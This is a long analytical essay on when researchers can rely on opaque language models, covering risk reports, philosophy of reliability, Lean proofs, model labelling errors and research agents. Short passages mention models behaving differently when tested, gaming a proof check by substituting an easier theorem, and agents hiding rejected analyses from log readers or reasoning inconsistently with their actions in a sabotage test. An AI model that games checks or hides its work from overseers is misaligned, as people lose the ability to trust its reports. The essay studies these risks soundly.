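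People who expect models to behave well nearly all the time still disagree about the danger. In *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, RohanS (2026) is about 90% confident that, on the vast majority of inputs, current models try to balance what developers and users intend, but thinks the few remaining inputs could still lead to catastrophe. Owen Cotton-Barratt replies that models with consistent unintended goals pose most of the risk, though rare bad goals make that outcome more likely.

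### How much reassurance the evidence gives

Anthropic has to judge its models' goals despite these uncertainties. Its *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects their behaviour broadly. The report bases the second claim partly on tests of the models, but acknowledges that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report, the company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

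Such ratings rely heavily on judgement. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but training may have taught the models to do well on those tests without changing how they behave elsewhere.

In October METR published an outside assessment by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the document. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and to a lesser extent because of safeguards and alignment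 training.

A judgment that risk is low because models have limited capabilities may no longer hold as those capabilities grow. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on much more non-public data, again judged catastrophic risk to be low. But it considered it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

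In the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues called Anthropic's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

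## Whether trust requires an explanation

METR's reviewers reached their judgement about Anthropic's models without needing to know how the models worked. Many people think that this is the wrong way round, and that nobody should trust a system until someone can explain it. Their argument has three premises:

1. Nobody can state why a language model gave a particular output.
2. A person has good grounds to believe an output only if somebody can state why the model gave it.
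3. A person should rely on an output only if they have good grounds to believe it.

So nobody should rely on what language models write. The researcher with the drug question should ignore the model's answer of yes, however often the model has been right before.

This conclusion is about reliance, which requires less than trust. Relying on something means acting as if it will work. People rely on a bathroom scale and replace it if it becomes inaccurate. Trusting someone usually also means expecting goodwill or honesty from them, which is why a patient whose doctor lied feels betrayed as well as inconvenienced. Whether a model could deserve that kind of trust depends partly on its goals, and the evidence about those is limited. The researcher's immediate decision is whether to rely on the model's answer.

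The need for an explanation also depends on whether the researcher wants to understand one output or know how often outputs are right. If the model has answered 92 of 100 similar questions correctly, the researcher can estimate how likely the next answer is to be right without explaining any of them. But if an explanation showed that the model based a particular "yes" on reports of a lawsuit, the researcher would have reason to discount that answer, however well the model did on the other 100 questions.

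### Steps that nobody can check

*The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) gives the usual definition of opacity in philosophy. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements. It is essentially opaque if, given the person's nature, they could not know them all. Humphreys was writing about simulations, which are too fast and complex for any group of people to follow.

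Durán and Formanek (2018) say in *Grounds for trust* that to know the elements, a person would need access to every step of the justification and the ability to check them all in a finite time. An open-weight language model gives researchers the access, but they still cannot check all the steps.

That is a severe standard, and much of computational science fails it. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, divides transparency into three kinds, so that people can ask for the kind they need:

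- Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm the system follows.
- Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries out that algorithm.
- Run transparency is knowing what happened on one occasion, including the hardware and the data.

A system can have any of these kinds of transparency without the others. Cosmic rays can corrupt the data stored on a balloon-borne telescope, and someone who understood the algorithm and the code perfectly would still miss the fault. With an open model, the researcher can get a good deal of run transparency by recording the exact prompt, parameters and random draw behind the model's "yes". Functional transparency is mostly missing, because training produced the algorithm and nobody wrote it down. The first premise is therefore true of complete explanations but already false of some partial ones, such as the one for the hidden "spider" step that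 researchers found and replaced.

### Grounds without an explanation

Durán and Formanek reject the second premise. They adapt reliabilism, a theory that the philosopher Alvin Goldman developed, according to which a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Their version, computational reliabilism, amounts to this:

If a person's belief in p results from m, and m is a reliable computer simulation, then the person is justified in believing p.

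The theory doesn't require the person to follow the steps inside m. Goldman compares m to an espresso machine. If the machine is reliable, one good cup makes another likely, whereas a good cup from an unreliable machine is luck. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends the theory from simulations to machine learning.

Durán and Formanek list four sources of reliability. One is a past record. Another is verification and validation, which means checking that a program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements. The third is robustness analysis, which means looking for results that different models share. The fourth is expert knowledge, which they consider rather weak by itself.

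Not all of this carries over to language models. There are no equations for drug safety to verify the model's answer against. In one example, researchers compared two flu simulations with very different structures, so agreement between them was evidence of robustness. But language models from different companies learn from much of the same public text, so three that answer yes may all be repeating the same mistake. That leaves the researcher mainly with validation against known answers and with the record.

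Some philosophers deny that a good track record is enough to justify trust. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) defends the view that justification requires reasons a person can reflect on, and argues that reflective knowledge, unlike reliability alone, can explain how human knowledge accumulates. This view has some merit, because a researcher whose only reason for trusting an answer is that the model is usually right has nothing to offer a colleague who doubts that particular answer.

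Durán and Formanek partly answer the objection because, unlike Goldman, they expect researchers to give reasons for thinking a method is reliable. Those reasons rest on other methods, which also need support, and Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where the chain ends. But this problem is hardly unique to computers, since a laboratory that checks a thermometer needs another instrument it already relies on.

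Creel's more practical objection is that a record of success, though it matters, explains nothing and can hide artifacts, unwanted results of the system's own workings. At the Large Hadron Collider, physicists keep only about 100 of the 600 million particle collisions they detect each second, and some considered letting a neural network choose which ones. If the network wrongly discarded an interesting kind of collision, its record would still look good because the evidence of its mistake would be gone. Physicists could keep a random sample of the discarded collisions, but a rare kind might not appear in it.

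Another of Creel's examples supports the other side at least as much. Nobody noticed errors in two popular cosmology programs until scientists ran the same model in both and compared the results, much as robustness analysis would recommend.

So the second premise is too strong. A good track record can give someone reason to believe an output that nobody can explain, provided the record covers the case at hand.

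### Which record counts

Suppose a language model is right on 92% of all drug questions, 97% of those about old drugs and 60% of those about drugs approved in the past year. For a researcher asking about a new drug, the relevant figure is 60%. But reliabilism gives no rule for how finely to divide the questions, and a fine enough division leaves no past cases from which to estimate reliability. Philosophers call this the generality problem.

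In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan discusses a neural network that classified photographs of skin lesions, reportedly better than dermatologists did. Its training images came mostly from people with white skin, so its record is weak evidence of how well it works for anyone else.

A model's track record can also become outdated if the model changes. *How should the advent of large language models affect the practice of science?* (Binz, Alaniz and colleagues, 2023) collects the views of four groups of scientists. One group, led by Eric Schulz, could not reproduce its own early results while revising a paper, probably because the provider had changed the model. The group recommends open models, which stay the same until the user changes them. Users of a commercial model can at least repeat a fixed set of questions at intervals, though this only detects changes that affect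 the answers to those questions.

A model that behaves differently when it detects a test is harder to assess, because a larger test does not correct the bias. Ten thousand questions reduce the random error in the score, but if the model answers more carefully during tests, all its answers are biased in the same direction. Its track record has to come from ordinary use, for instance from checking a random sample of its answers, though this covers only the situations that have come up so far.

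### Predicting success on new tasks

Working out what makes questions hard for a model is a better method than counting its past successes. In a 2026 Nature paper, *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues did this for 15 language models without looking inside any of them.

Researchers in one study wrote 18 scales, each running from 0 to 5 or more, for what a question demands, such as logical reasoning, attention or knowledge of the natural sciences. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale, and its ratings agreed well with those of five people. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time.

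One small reasoning model had an ability level of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning. It answered 90.5% of questions correctly on a school mathematics benchmark that typically demands about level 2, but 13.3% on an olympiad benchmark that demands around level 4 or 5. Both benchmarks supposedly test mathematical reasoning. Comparing the model's ability with each benchmark's demands explains the difference in scores without describing the model's computation.

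The team also trained a simple classifier to predict from the ratings whether a model would answer a question correctly. In the table, discrimination is the chance that the classifier gives a higher score to a question the model gets right than to one it gets wrong, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted and actual success rates.

| Questions to predict | Discrimination | Calibration error |
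|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| Tasks left out of the classifier's training | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| Whole benchmarks left out of its training | 0.75 | 0.04 |

The team fine-tuned a language model to make the same predictions from the text of the questions. It did as well on familiar tasks, but its discrimination fell to 0.79 on new ones. A model's average score, the figure companies usually publish, has a discrimination of 0.5 because it gives every question the same chance of a correct answer.

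This partly answers the worry about new inputs. At 0.75, the classifier still ranks one pair in four in the wrong order. The models were from the generation of GPT-4o and o1, and Zhou and colleagues say that the battery has very few good questions at the top of the scales, where newer models need testing. The scales also measure a model's abilities but not yet its propensities. They might show that a model can answer the drug question, but not whether it will say yes to please the person asking.

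### Aspirin, doctors and accountability

Medicine has long relied on treatments that nobody could explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone understood how it worked, and they are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they reasoned that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that they were wrong.

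Those who put accuracy first conclude that an AI system should be tested carefully for a particular use, and used if it does better than the alternatives. According to *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI*, several authors have even suggested that putting interpretability ahead of accuracy may be a "lethal prejudice", because a less accurate system misses more disease.

Both sides cite a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as safer than average. These patients did die less often, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. The network's developers therefore preferred a less accurate model in which they could see and change the weight given to asthma. Defenders of accuracy reply that the network was right about what happens under normal care, and that the mistake would be to use it to decide who needs intensive care. They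 are right, but someone had to notice what the prediction depended on to see that mistake, because a good accuracy score would not have revealed it.

*The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* argues that doctors may prefer a system they can interpret to a more accurate one they can't. The more accurate system doesn't help a hospital if its doctors ignore it. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the debate, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act on their own, but not against every medical AI system that lacks an explanation.

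Doctors' reasoning is opaque, like that of language models. Experienced clinicians weigh a patient's age, other illnesses and appearance in ways nobody has written down, and the reasons they give afterwards may be rationalisations. Schulz's group, in the collection by Binz and colleagues, therefore compares language models to research assistants, who can do excellent work but also make mistakes.

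The standard reply is that people can be questioned, punished and held responsible. Questioning is the weakest part of this reply, because a researcher can also question a model, and both a model and a doctor may invent their explanations. Punishment matters more, because the risk of losing a licence gives a doctor a reason to check the trials before saying yes, and a model has no career to lose. In the same collection, Emily Bender, Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West object that language models produce text without any accountability for its accuracy.

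Someone else can take the responsibility, such as the company or the person who acts on the answer. But Hedfeld (2026) argues in *Language Models as a Challenge for Business Ethics* that competition gives companies good commercial reasons to keep their data and testing methods secret, which makes it harder for outsiders to assess the harm their models do.

One doctor's bad habit affects that doctor's patients, but the same fault in a widely used model appears everywhere the model is used. A second opinion from the same model will probably repeat it.

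The comparison with people shows that reliance doesn't always need an explanation, but not that a model deserves the reliance doctors get, because much of people's reliance on doctors rests on examinations, supervision and penalties.

### Using an answer without believing it

The third premise fails in a simpler way, because people can use an output without believing it. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) relies on an old distinction between the context of discovery, in which scientists come up with ideas, and the context of justification, in which they show that the ideas are right. Opacity matters for justification but often not for discovery.

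Duede's main example comes from the mathematics of knots. Researchers suspected a connection between a knot's geometry and an algebraic property called its signature. They trained a neural network to predict the signature from the geometry, and it was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, so a connection probably existed. They then measured which geometric quantities affected the predictions most, and three stood out. The mathematicians used those three to form a conjecture that they could try to prove. A proof can be checked without knowing how the network made its predictions.

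Duede calls such networks fully opaque, but this example doesn't quite fit that description. Finding the three quantities was a small piece of explanation, and without it the mathematicians would have known only that some connection existed.

*From Hallucination to Reliability* (2025) objects that a reliabilist cannot cleanly separate discovery from justification, since scientists also use a method's track record to decide which ideas to pursue. That seems right, but a method can be useful for discovery with a much worse record than justification requires. A model whose suggestions are correct one time in ten is worth using if each takes an afternoon to test, but not if each takes a three-year clinical trial. For the drug question, the researcher can treat the model's yes as a reason to look for trials, and then base the claim on the trials.

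Duede is stricter than Durán and Formanek about outputs that scientists present as findings. Duede argues that accuracy on test data typically falls short of what most disciplines demand for such outputs.

Sullivan asks instead when an opaque model helps people understand the world. She sees the obstacle as "link uncertainty", a lack of outside evidence connecting the model to what it is supposed to be about. Three equally opaque neural networks illustrate the point.

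| What the network predicts | Outside evidence for the link |
|---|---|
| Skin cancer, from photographs of moles | Strong: doctors already know that a mole's appearance indicates cancer |
| Future diseases, from medical records | Partial: the network may be picking up doctors' decisions to order tests |
| Sexual orientation, from dating-site photographs | Very weak: grooming and photographic conventions may explain the result |

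Given five photographs of each person, the last network could tell a gay man from a straight man in 91% of pairs. Its developers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth shape both faces and sexual orientation. The result doesn't support that theory, because a network that had learned about hairstyles could score just as well. A network's reliability may justify believing its predictions without justifying a theory of why they work. Critics of Sullivan add that even a well-supported link between a model and a phenomenon may not be enough for understanding, if understanding means being able to explain the phenomenon.

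### Models that people can read

All these positions take the opaque model as given, but Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that developers should build models that are interpretable in the first place. Rudin thinks that trying to explain black boxes after the fact is likely to perpetuate bad practice, and gives possible replacements for them in criminal justice, healthcare and computer vision.

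*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) doubts whether a high-stakes decision ever requires a black box. The usual objection to interpretable models is that they are less accurate, but the paper argues that most people never try to build one. It does not object to black boxes for low-stakes work such as recognising handwriting or placing advertisements.

This advice fits a narrow task with a fixed set of inputs, such as scoring the risk that a patient will return to hospital. It is much harder to follow for a program that has to answer any question in ordinary language. But a researcher can often split the job. A language model can find the trials, and the decisive step can be a calculation that anyone can check. If 24 of 1,000 treated patients and 12 of 1,000 untreated patients fell ill, then

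relative risk = (24 ÷ 1,000) ÷ (12 ÷ 1,000) = 2

and nobody needs to know how the model found the papers, so long as someone confirms the numbers and searches for trials it missed.

How much care a model's answer requires depends on how serious a mistake would be. Sullivan, in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, argues that higher stakes call for both more outside testing and more transparency. Researchers need little of either when they use an answer to choose which paper to read next, but a great deal of both when the answer could take a drug off the market.

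### When an explanation persuades too well

Even if an explanation is not necessary, it might help people decide which answers to accept, and the lack of one can put them off. Creel cites evidence that doctors distrust diagnostic tools that give no reasons, and so don't use them, even when the tools reduce errors.

*Cognitive Performance Under AI Advice* argues that reliance should rise and fall with the quality of the advice, so people can fail by accepting bad advice or by rejecting good advice. People make both mistakes. Studies reviewed in *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo* found that people sometimes avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it forecasts better than the alternative, and at other times give algorithmic advice more weight than human judgement.

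Researchers have to measure both how often users accept wrong answers and how often they reject right ones, as a hypothetical example shows. A model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. A user sees the answers alone, with explanations that make every answer more convincing, or with explanations that expose mistakes.

| Explanation | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers rejected (of 20) | Good decisions |
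|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 5 | 75 |
| Convincing | 78 | 1 | 79 |
| Revealing | 78 | 15 | 93 |

With the convincing explanations, the user now accepts 19 of the 20 wrong answers and would have done slightly better by accepting everything. The explanations would still look like a success in a study that reported only the total, because they raise it from 75 to 79.

*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports an experiment in which dermatologists who trusted an AI system more made better use of its correct advice but were worse at resisting its incorrect advice. Trust accounted for only 5.8% of the variation in how much they relied on the system. If explanations work mainly by increasing trust, they should bring the same benefit and harm.

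Making people think for themselves first did not improve overall performance in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, where participants judged whether two photographs showed the same person. Some saw the AI's advice straight away, and others saw it only if they asked. Those who asked were more likely to follow the advice, whether it was right or wrong, probably because they asked when they were unsure. Those who did not ask avoided some of the AI's mistakes but also missed some of its correct answers.

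These results are about trust and the timing of advice. Explanations could be more useful if they gave people something to check. An explanation such as "Several large trials found a higher risk" makes an answer of "yes" more convincing but doesn't help the researcher tell whether it is wrong. If the explanation named a trial and gave the disease rate in each group, the researcher could look it up and reject the answer if the trial didn't exist or the rates were reversed.

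## Using opaque models for research tasks

If a model's explanation names a trial and gives its figures, the researcher can look them up. Research tasks also differ in how much people can check. Some have a strict, easy test that works however the model produced its output, while checking others takes about as much effort as doing the work without a model. The table lists tasks roughly from the easiest output to check to the hardest.

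| Task | How to check the output | What the check can miss | Unknown that does most damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem | Have a program verify every step | Whether it is the intended theorem, and whose ideas it uses | Knowledge |
| Labelling texts | Label a random sample by hand | Errors too rare to show up in the sample | Reasoning |
| Reviewing literature | Compare each claim with the cited paper | Papers and results left out | Knowledge |
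| Simulating survey respondents | Survey real people | Questions and groups outside that survey | Knowledge |
| Running a whole study | Read the code and logs, repeat the experiment | Analyses that the model ran but did not record | Goal |

### Proofs that a computer can check

Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write theorems and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. Its core program accepts a step only if it follows logically from what came before. The check is the same whether the proof came from a person or a language model, or was found by luck, so nobody needs to understand how the proof was found to believe the theorem. Reliabilists would rely on the model's track record, but Lean's check provides evidence about the proof itself.

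Mathematicians had a trust problem before language models. No one can personally verify every result they build on, so they tend to rely on people they know and journals they trust. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that a formal proof removes the need for this trust. Writing one used to take specialist skill, but according to Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026), any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can now verify their own papers.

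On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 mathematics problems. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so the release covered about one in eleven. A strict check makes such a low rate tolerable, because failed attempts waste only computing time.

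About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, so most had not gone through that check. OpenAI withdrew three papers, none of which had Lean code, the day after their release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) attributes the withdrawals to a single sign error, which broke an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on.

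Even when a proof is written as code, someone has to confirm that the theorem stated in Lean is the theorem in the paper. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, describes how a programmer might write Fermat's Last Theorem as "for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ". This statement is false in Lean, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement but will never accept a proof of it.

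A formal statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous than a false one, because Lean will accept its proof. For about 38 of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code didn't state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question from 1960, but its code covers only a corollary, so Lean has not checked the main result. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main theorem.

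Checking a statement can take a lot of work. The company Axiom used AI to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest proofs in mathematics. Understanding what the Lean theorem says requires reading about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post's author had not met anyone who had carefully checked the definitions for the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases. Running the proof check can also be hard. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and the author's computer ran out of memory. The author found no reason to expect the OpenAI papers to fail such checks, but nobody had yet done them for many of the papers.

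OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists was examined more closely, and a committee of five outside experts accepted it in November. The theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, and the proof shows that a pure version of it is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) write in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". OpenAI's first formal theorem was slightly too weak to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory, so the committee wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed. In an earlier statement, Douglas and colleagues described the work as comparing the definitions with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, which takes people who know both fields.

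The committee also found that OpenAI's submission did not properly credit the earlier work that the construction builds on. Lean cannot detect this, because a proof's validity does not depend on who had the idea. Finding out whose work the model drew on requires tracing the model's knowledge to its source, and even a perfect proof does not help with that.

The model's goal matters much less here than in other tasks. Even if its only goal is to pass the check, it still has to produce a valid proof, unless it can substitute an easier theorem or exploit a fault in Lean. Both are possible, and developers had to repair such a fault in 2026. But people can look for a substituted theorem by reading the statement, without knowing the model's goal.

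### Labels that are mostly right

Social scientists often need labels for more texts than they can read. People can check a model's labels by labeling a random sample themselves and comparing the two sets, though no program can verify a label the way Lean verifies a proof.

Suppose the researcher with the drug question collects posts by people who take the drug, and a model marks the ones that report a side effect. In truth, 20% do. The model's sensitivity is the share of those posts that it marks, and its specificity is the share of the other posts that it leaves unmarked. If both are 90%,

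measured share = (0.20 × 0.90) + (0.80 × 0.10) = 0.26

The model labels nine in ten posts correctly but overcounts those that report a side effect by almost a third. Posts that don't report one are four times as common, so false alarms outnumber misses.

Comparing groups can be worse. Suppose half the posts come from a patient forum, where specificity is 95%, and half from social media, where people joke about the drug and specificity is 85%.

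| | Patient forum | Social media |
|---|---|---|
| True share reporting a side effect | 20% | 20% |
| Correctly marked | 18% | 18% |
| Wrongly marked | 4% | 12% |
| Measured share | 22% | 30% |

The difference of eight percentage points isn't real, and collecting more posts only makes it look more certain. The difference is about four times its standard error with 1,000 posts in each group, and about 13 times with 10,000.

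The researcher can correct this by labelling a random sample of posts from each group by hand. With 1 for a side effect and 0 for none,

corrected share = measured share + average of (hand label − model label)

In a typical sample of 200 social media posts, the model would raise 24 false alarms and miss four side effects. The correction is therefore (4 − 24) ÷ 200 = −0.10, which lowers the estimate from 30% to 20%. In 200 forum posts, it would raise eight false alarms and miss four side effects, so the correction is −0.02 and the estimate falls from 22% to 20%. The researcher has to calculate the correction separately for each group, because a single correction from the combined sample would be −0.06, giving 24% for social media and 16% for forums and leaving the false difference as large as before.

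This works without any account of how the model chose its labels, but those labels add little information in the group where the model makes the most mistakes. For social media, the 200 hand labels alone would give a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points, and the correction reduces it only to about 5, even if the model labelled many thousands of posts. On the forum, where the model makes fewer errors, the correction reduces the margin to about 3.4.

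### How often the labels lead to a wrong conclusion

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how much such errors matter in practice. Its title borrows from "p-hacking", which means trying different analyses until one gives a significant result.

1. They collected 37 labelling tasks from published social science studies, with labels that people had already made. In one, annotators had marked sentences from British party manifestos as economically left-wing or right-wing.
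2. They had 18 models label the same texts, using at least five wordings of the prompt for each task. This produced 13 million labels.
3. They wrote 2,361 hypotheses that a researcher might test, such as that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing sentences than Labour ones.
4. They ran the same statistical test on the human labels and on each set of model labels, and counted the model's conclusion as wrong if the two disagreed.

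A false positive is a difference that appears only with the model's labels. A miss is a difference that appears only with the human labels, and a reversal is a significant difference in the opposite direction. The overall measure is

risk = (false positive rate + miss rate + reversal rate) ÷ 2

The team divides by two because false positives can occur only where the human labels show no difference, and the other two types of error can occur only where the labels show a difference.

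| Source of labels | False positives | Misses | Reversals | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 31.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% | 31.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 50.3% |
| Random labels | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% | 52.6% |

The smallest model was hardly better than random labels by this measure. Risk also varied with the task, from about 5% for detecting humour to more than 65% for some models on tasks such as classifying political ideology. On one task, some models' labels were 93% accurate but still led to the wrong conclusion half the time. Even when GPT-4o found a real difference, its estimate of the size was within 10% of the correct value in only 2.7% of cases.

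Part of the risk comes from how strictly the study counts errors. If the human labels give a p-value of 0.049 and the model's labels give 0.051, this counts as an error, although the two results are almost the same. Errors were most common near the threshold of 0.05, but they stayed frequent well away from it. The models tested are also old by now. Larger ones did better, though the gain was shrinking. Moving from 8 to 70 billion parameters reduced the risk for Llama only from 36.6% to 31.6%. Current models probably label more accurately, but the study doesn't show how much safer their conclusions are.

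The study's advice about prompts is less well founded. Baumann and colleagues found that prompt style accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in errors, and took this as evidence that careful prompting offers little protection. But all the factors together explained only about 15% of the variation, so most of what determines whether a conclusion is wrong is unknown.

A researcher who wants a particular result can exploit the choice of model and prompt. For 94.4% of hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination produced a significant one. Even with only the seven best models, the figure was about 70%. Here the researcher has the harmful goal, and the published paper may show no sign of it.

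Hand labels gave the best protection against false positives. Using only 100 hand labels and no model labels brought the false positive rate to about 10%. Statistical corrections, including one based on the same principle as the formula above, also controlled false positives but raised the rate of misses by up to 60 percentage points. This would be expected if accurate margins of error are often too wide to detect the difference. Yet when the team reviewed 85 papers that recommended language models for labelling, they found that 48 did not discuss validation.

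The damage here comes mainly from not knowing how the model reasons. If the researcher knew that the model counted any mention of a headache as a side effect, even in a joke, they could predict which group it would misclassify. The hand-labelled sample measures the resulting errors but doesn't identify their cause.

### Reviews of the literature

When a language model writes a literature review, the researcher can check every claim against the paper it cites, although the model may not have taken the claim from that paper, even if the paper supports it. Checking whether the review omits papers it should include is much harder.

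*A pragmatic workflow for integrating large language models into toxicological risk assessment* (Bassan, Amberg and colleagues, September 2026) reports a case study in which the team used mainly ChatGPT to help set a permitted daily exposure for the chemical acetyl tributyl citrate. A permitted daily exposure is the amount a person could take in every day without an expected risk to health. The model was useful for sorting papers, extracting details of studies and summarising them. But its outputs varied, partly because of random sampling and partly because experts can defend different conclusions from the same evidence. The team did not design the study to measure error rates.

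It proposes separating the work into searching, extracting and summarising, with people responsible for the conclusions. This is sensible because each stage can then be checked separately. The researcher can check the search against a list of trials they already know, and the extracted figures against the papers. If a model goes straight from the question to a finished review, missing trials and misread numbers are hard to notice.

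Bassan and colleagues cite a report of false statements at a rate near 1% on narrow tasks with structured outputs and expert review. Even a rate that low adds up. Suppose the drug review needs ten figures from each of 40 trials, and each figure has a 1% chance of being wrong. The researcher should expect four errors, and the chance of having none is

0.99⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.018

or less than 2%. One of the four might be the swapped disease rates that turn a no into a yes.

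Systems that accept uploaded documents often don't pass the whole text to the model. They select the sections that seem most relevant, so a table of side effects at the back of a trial report may never reach it. A review based on the model's output would then omit those side effects, and a reader could not tell whether the trial had found any.

A cited paper can also be real but discredited. According to the AI Incident Database, Weikuan Gu and colleagues asked ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. Its answers referred to retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in only three. The model is old and the sample is small, but a reader could have found each retraction by opening the paper's page.

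It is often unclear what to compare a model's review with. *On the Use of Large Language Models for Qualitative Synthesis* (Pizard, Moreira and colleagues, 2025) cites an examination of 328 software engineering reviews that interpret findings in words instead of averaging numbers. The examiners could not identify the method of synthesis in 274 of them. People wrote those reviews, mostly before language models existed. A model can make this weakness worse by producing a fluent synthesis whose method nobody can state.

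In literature reviews, the most harmful unknown is where the model's claims come from. A sentence about a drug may summarise the trial the model was given or repeat something common in its training data, and readers can't tell which unless the two conflict.

### Simulated survey respondents

Some social scientists have tried replacing the people they study with language models, which can produce thousands of survey answers for very little money. They describe a person to a model, for example a 60-year-old woman from Ohio who votes Republican, and ask it to answer the survey as she would.

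In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024), James Bisbee and colleagues tested whether ChatGPT could stand in for survey respondents. They had it take on the characteristics of people in a large American election survey and rate how warmly they felt towards various social and political groups. The average ratings were close to those from the real survey, but the simulated answers varied less, and relationships between a person's characteristics and their ratings often differed from those in the real data. More recent models may do better on all of these measures.

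Too little variation is a serious fault because statistical tests use variation to estimate how certain a result is. If two groups of 100 people differ by 5 points on a scale from 0 to 100, that difference will look more certain when the scores within each group vary less.

| | Real respondents | Simulated respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Typical spread of answers (standard deviation) | 25 | 10 |
| Standard error of the difference | 3.5 | 1.4 |
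| Difference ÷ standard error | 1.4 | 3.5 |

A difference is usually called significant if it is at least about twice its standard error. The simulated survey easily meets this threshold and the real one does not, although both show the same 5-point difference. Adding simulated people increases the ratio of the difference to its standard error without adding any information about real people.

The only direct way to check simulated survey answers is to survey real people, which removes much of the reason for simulating them. A match on one set of questions is weak evidence about another, because the model's training data may include the results of well-known surveys, and the model may have recalled those results rather than predicted them. For a new question, such as how patients would react to a warning about a drug, there are no published results to recall. The model may then rely on stereotypes,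 and the researcher cannot tell from its answers whether it has. Simulated answers are more defensible for testing a draft questionnaire, because any confusing questions they fail to reveal will show up once real people answer it.

### Agents that run the study

An agent is a system in which a language model plans a task, uses tools and acts on the results. *Advancing the Scientific Method with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Khan and colleagues, 2025) reviews agents that design gene-editing experiments, propose hypotheses and carry out chemical syntheses. Unlike a fixed program, the model in the chemistry example could deal with unexpected situations. That flexibility also makes the agent harder to check, because nobody specified in advance everything it would do.

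A chemical synthesis offers some protection, since a laboratory can test whether the product is the right compound. A data analysis may offer none. If an agent tries 20 independent analyses of a drug with no effect and reports only the best one, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

The final paper could describe that one analysis accurately, and a reader who repeated it on the same data would get the same result.

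Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah examined this kind of fault in *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025). They tested two open-source systems that carry out machine learning research from idea to finished paper, looking for convenient benchmark choices, test data leaks, misused metrics and results selected after the fact. They found several of these problems, which people could detect much more effectively from the logs and code than from the paper alone. This result is useful because a record of what the agent did is far easier to obtain than an explanation of its computation.

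Logs are less reliable when the agent's goal is in doubt. An agent might report only some of its analyses because it aims to produce a publishable result, or because it learned sloppy habits from published papers. In the first case, it would have a reason to hide the rejected analyses if it expected someone to read the logs. In Anthropic's sabotage test, written reasoning did not always match actions, so this concern is not just theoretical. But the testers set up the sabotage in advance, so the test is weak evidence of how often an agent would start sabotage in ordinary work.

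### Getting the same result twice

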